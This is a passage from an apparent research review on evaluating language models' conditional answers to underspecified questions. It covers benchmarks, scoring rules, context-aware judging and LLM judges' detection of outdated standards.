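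With this method, GPT-3.5 matched 64.6% of answers exactly, and 52.9% when its conditions also had to be right. GPT-4 reached 70.8% and 56.9%. Both had an advantage because Lin and colleagues gave them only the relevant sections of each page. On the questions with conditional answers, GPT-3.5 got 56.0% of the answers but only 18.9% with the right conditions, up from 13.1% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

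When GPT-3.5 did the logic itself instead of leaving it to the computer program, its score with conditions fell from 52.9% to 36.7%, although its answers were just as accurate. When it did the whole task in one pass, it also listed more missing conditions per conditional answer, an average of 1.67 instead of 1.27. Lin and colleagues think it more often treated a condition as unmentioned. A user would then see a branch for a situation they had already ruled out.

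### Stating the condition before the answer

The tests on government pages mostly concern personal facts, such as whether a relative has a job. *CondAmbigQA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes questions that don't specify a framework, such as when the United States left the gold standard. The answer is 1933 if leaving means Americans could no longer exchange dollars for gold, 1968 if it means the law no longer required gold reserves behind the currency, and 1971 if it means foreign governments could no longer exchange dollars for gold either.

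The dataset has 2,000 questions with relevant Wikipedia passages. For each question, GPT-4o drafted a list of conditions, each with an answer and citations, and human annotators reviewed them. Eight models then produced the same kind of list, and a language model scored their answers from 0 to 1 against the reference. The average answer score was 0.20 when models answered from the passages without considering conditions, 0.32 when they first wrote their own conditions, and 0.39 when they received the correct ones.

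Part of the first gain probably comes from the format, because a single answer can't match a reference that contains several. The second gain is harder to attribute to the format, and suggests that models often fail to see what the answer depends on even when they can find the facts. GPT-4o scored about the same with its own conditions (0.56) as with the reference conditions (0.57), but it had helped to write the reference, so this result may be weak evidence of its ability.

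GPT-4o gave slightly too few answers per question, while four other models gave about one too many. The models' conditions were often too vague to separate the cases. Gemma 2, for example, described the "abandonment of the gold standard in the early 20th century", which fits 1933 at best and leaves out the two later dates. A user needs conditions that distinguish each answer from the others, such as "for American citizens" and "for foreign governments".

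Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, to list each reading of a request with its answer. The reward depended on whether the request was ambiguous:

- for an ambiguous request, correct answers found ÷ all correct answers;
- for a clear request, correct answers found ÷ all answers given.

A model that gives three answers to a clear question, one of them right, earns only a third of the reward. On ambiguous questions about a passage of text, the trained model found every correct answer 61% of the time, up from 46% before training. On ambiguous database requests, the share rose from 4% to 74%. It also rose from 9% to 49% on a separate set of database requests that the model hadn't trained on, so the improvement wasn't limited to the training dataset.

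It still gave too many answers. On clear questions about a passage, only 41% of its answers matched the correct one, the same as before training. For the database requests, the figure was 75%. Saparina and Lapata argue that extra readings are better than a silent wrong guess where safety is at stake. That is reasonable for the phone call but less so for supermarket opening hours.

Most of these requests are ambiguously worded rather than missing a country, and the model can find every answer in the text or database it receives. An assistant that writes branches for Germany and California, however, has to know or look up both laws. It also has to match each rule to the right jurisdiction, which some models in the CrossLex test often failed to do.

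### Answer keys with one answer

If a benchmark accepts only "21" as the drinking age, an answer of "21" gets full marks even though it doesn't say where that age applies. "21 in US states, 18 in Australia" is also correct and more useful, but it fails if the benchmark requires an exact match.

Even the scoring in ConditionalQA, which allows several answers, penalises extra ones. If a model gives m answers and the key has n, with m greater than n, the score is multiplied by

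e^(1 − m/n)

A model that gives the one correct answer and adds a second scores 0.37 instead of 1. This penalty sensibly discourages models from listing every possibility, but it also lowers the score of a model that finds a real case the annotators missed.

Incomplete questions are common in standard benchmarks. One from Google's Natural Questions is "Who is the richest club in the championship?", which leaves out the competition, the date and what counts as rich. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) found that leading models scored significantly worse on such questions than on complete ones. Adding the missing details without changing the accepted answer consistently improved the scores. Many of the original "errors" may therefore have been reasonable answers for a context other than the answer key's. Training a model to do well on the original questions also teaches it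 to guess the intended context without mentioning it.

Some newer tests grade how a model handles missing details in a question. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), the grader sorts replies by whether they ask a question, state an assumption and proceed, or show no sign of noticing what is missing. This distinguishes stated assumptions from silent ones, which the national audits in English and Chinese did not do. But the grader puts a reply that gives several explicit interpretations in the same class as one that states a single assumption, and the label doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. Kirichenko and colleagues likewise told their AbstentionBench grader to credit replies that cover each possible meaning, so a reply could earn credit even if it wrongly gave Australia's drinking age as 25.

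*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) grades responses against a simulated user who has one meaning in mind and a list of the details they care about. Any reasonable assumption is acceptable for the other details, so a grader can't demand a branch for every country.

For questions about law, a grader could mark the same reply several times, once for each plausible user. If the question is whether the user can legally record a phone call, "Yes" would pass for a user in Leeds but fail for users in Berlin and Los Angeles. The conditional answer would pass for all three. "Recording laws vary" wouldn't mislead any of them but wouldn't help them either, so the grader needs separate marks for harmful and useless answers.

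### Giving judges the missing context

Many evaluations have no answer key, so a person or another model compares two replies and chooses the better one. If the question leaves out context, each judge may assume something different. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) therefore gave the judges the missing context as follow-up questions and answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", one pair might be "Do you have hypertension?" and "Yes."

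They started with 3,580 queries from five benchmarks and kept the 1,881 that three language models agreed needed more context. Language models then wrote follow-up questions, each with several possible answers. When 251 people checked a sample, they judged about 76% of the follow-up questions important.

Malaviya and colleagues then compared three pairs of models in three settings. In the first, neither the models nor the judges saw the context. In the second, only the judges saw it. In the third, both did. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which judges preferred each of two models. The rest were ties.

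| Who had the context | People chose GPT-4o | People chose Gemini 1.5 Flash | Model judges chose GPT-4o | Model judges chose Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40 | 49 | 39 | 53 |
| Judges only | 41 | 51 | 54 | 46 |
| Models and judges | 53 | 33 | 68 | 32 |

When both the answering models and the judges had context, GPT-4o overtook Gemini among human and model judges alike. But the answers had also changed, so this mainly shows that GPT-4o made better use of the context. The middle row is a cleaner test of the grading because its answers came from the same prompt as those in the first row. There, only the model judges reversed their ranking. The human figures are also uncertain, since they cover fewer than 100 queries per setting and Gemini's initial lead was 40 queries to 33.

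Context also made judges agree more often. Malaviya and colleagues measured the share of judges who sided with the majority on each query. When only the judges received the context, this share rose by 8 to 11 points among models and by 3 to 5 points among people, though the increases for people were not statistically significant. Without context, human agreement was only 66% to 71%. A two-to-one split among three judges gives 67%, so the human judges were often split when they had to guess what the user wanted.

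When judges had context, they also cited style, length or tone less often and relevance and correctness more often. This matters for conditional answers because a judge who doesn't know where the user is may well prefer a short, confident "Yes".

The middle setting can also show which users a default answer suits. Malaviya and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate GPT-4o's ordinary answers for different kinds of user. The answers seemed to best fit people in Western cultures, people on middle or high incomes, and young and middle-aged adults. They also suited users with a basic understanding of the topic better than experts. Human ratings of 75 queries supported the results moderately well for age (correlation of 0.65) and culture (0.53), but only weakly for income (0.28).

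Most of the queries in these benchmarks were open-ended requests, and much of the missing context concerned preferences, such as the budget for a holiday. The method should work better when the missing context is the user's country, because a judge who knows that the user is in Berlin can check the answer against German law instead of imagining what the user would like.

### Do judges notice an outdated rule?

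An LLM judge can identify the right country and still approve an answer based on a law that no longer applies. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested four models for this kind of error using internet technical standards, because the official index records which document replaced which and when.

For each of 48 cases in which a new document replaced an old one, Shah and colleagues wrote an answer that cited the old document after its replacement. They also wrote three correct answers for comparison: one that cited the new document, one that cited the old document for a date before its replacement, and one that cited an older standard that a newer one had updated but not replaced. The judges saw the titles, dates and summaries of both documents. A fault counted as caught only if the judge gave the right reason, since a judge that objected to everything old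 would otherwise score well.

When the judges also received a correct record of replacements, each caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 outdated documents as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 faults each judge caught.

| Judge | Documents only | With the incomplete record | With the incomplete record and a warning |
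|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

All four judges did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. They usually approved the outdated answer without comment, even though they had the newer document. Changing "in force" to "no replacement recorded", which was true, didn't restore their ability to catch outdated answers. Warning them that the record was incomplete restored it for three judges, but also brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5, for example, wrongly objected to 8 of the 48 standards that a newer one had only updated, compared with none when it relied on the record. The warning seems to have made the judges disregard the record rather than weigh it better.

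The judges almost never objected to an old document when the question concerned a date before its replacement. In the Chinese court cases, by contrast, models often cited the new Civil Code for old events. The judges' task was much easier, because they only had to compare the one date stated in each question with the dates of two documents.

Statutes are harder to check than technical standards because legislators usually amend a few sentences and leave the rest. Anyone who grades legal answers against a stored set of laws could be relying on outdated ones. If the set still contained Germany's old rule that a tenant must object in a signed letter, the judge scoring the answers might approve that answer for an objection sent in 2025. Graders should tell the judge when the set was last updated, and check answers with an ordinary database search wherever the record is reliable.

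### Are conditional answers too long?

One objection to conditional answers is that users must read rules that don't apply to them and work out which one does. The evidence on answer length is limited. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) includes a study in which 11 people used AI assistants for health questions. They tended to scan the longer answers for relevant information, whereas participants in an earlier study with shorter answers more often read everything. When asked, though, the 11 participants tended to say they valued the longer, more comprehensive answers.

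People may not use what they say they value. Only one of ten participants directly answered the assistant's clarifying questions, while nearly everyone did in the earlier study. The questions came in the middle or at the end of a long answer, so some participants may have missed them, and one thought they were rhetorical. Eleven people are too few to settle the matter, but the result is a good reason to keep a conditional answer short and put its question on a separate line.

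The phone call example is just over 70 words long, and a user can stop after the second sentence if both they and their boss are in Britain. Covering Germany and California together helps keep it short. Saparina and Lapata limit their model to five readings and suggest that a clarifying question may work better when there are more.

Their results also bear on whether listing the answers is worse than asking a clarifying question. On questions about a passage, their model's answers scored 83% for similarity to the reference, compared with 75% for an earlier system that asked for clarification. The two systems used different underlying models, and a simulated user answered the clarifying questions, so this is weak evidence that the format made the difference. The higher score also shows only that the right answer was somewhere in the list. None of these studies tested whether people pick the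 branch that applies to them.

The objection that the user has to work out which condition applies is strongest when this takes expert knowledge. A tenant can easily tell whether their flat is in Scotland or England, but deciding whether their agreement is a licence or a lease is a legal problem that may be harder than the one they asked about. In that case the assistant should explain how to tell the two apart, or ask about the facts that decide it, such as whether the tenant can keep the landlord out of the room.
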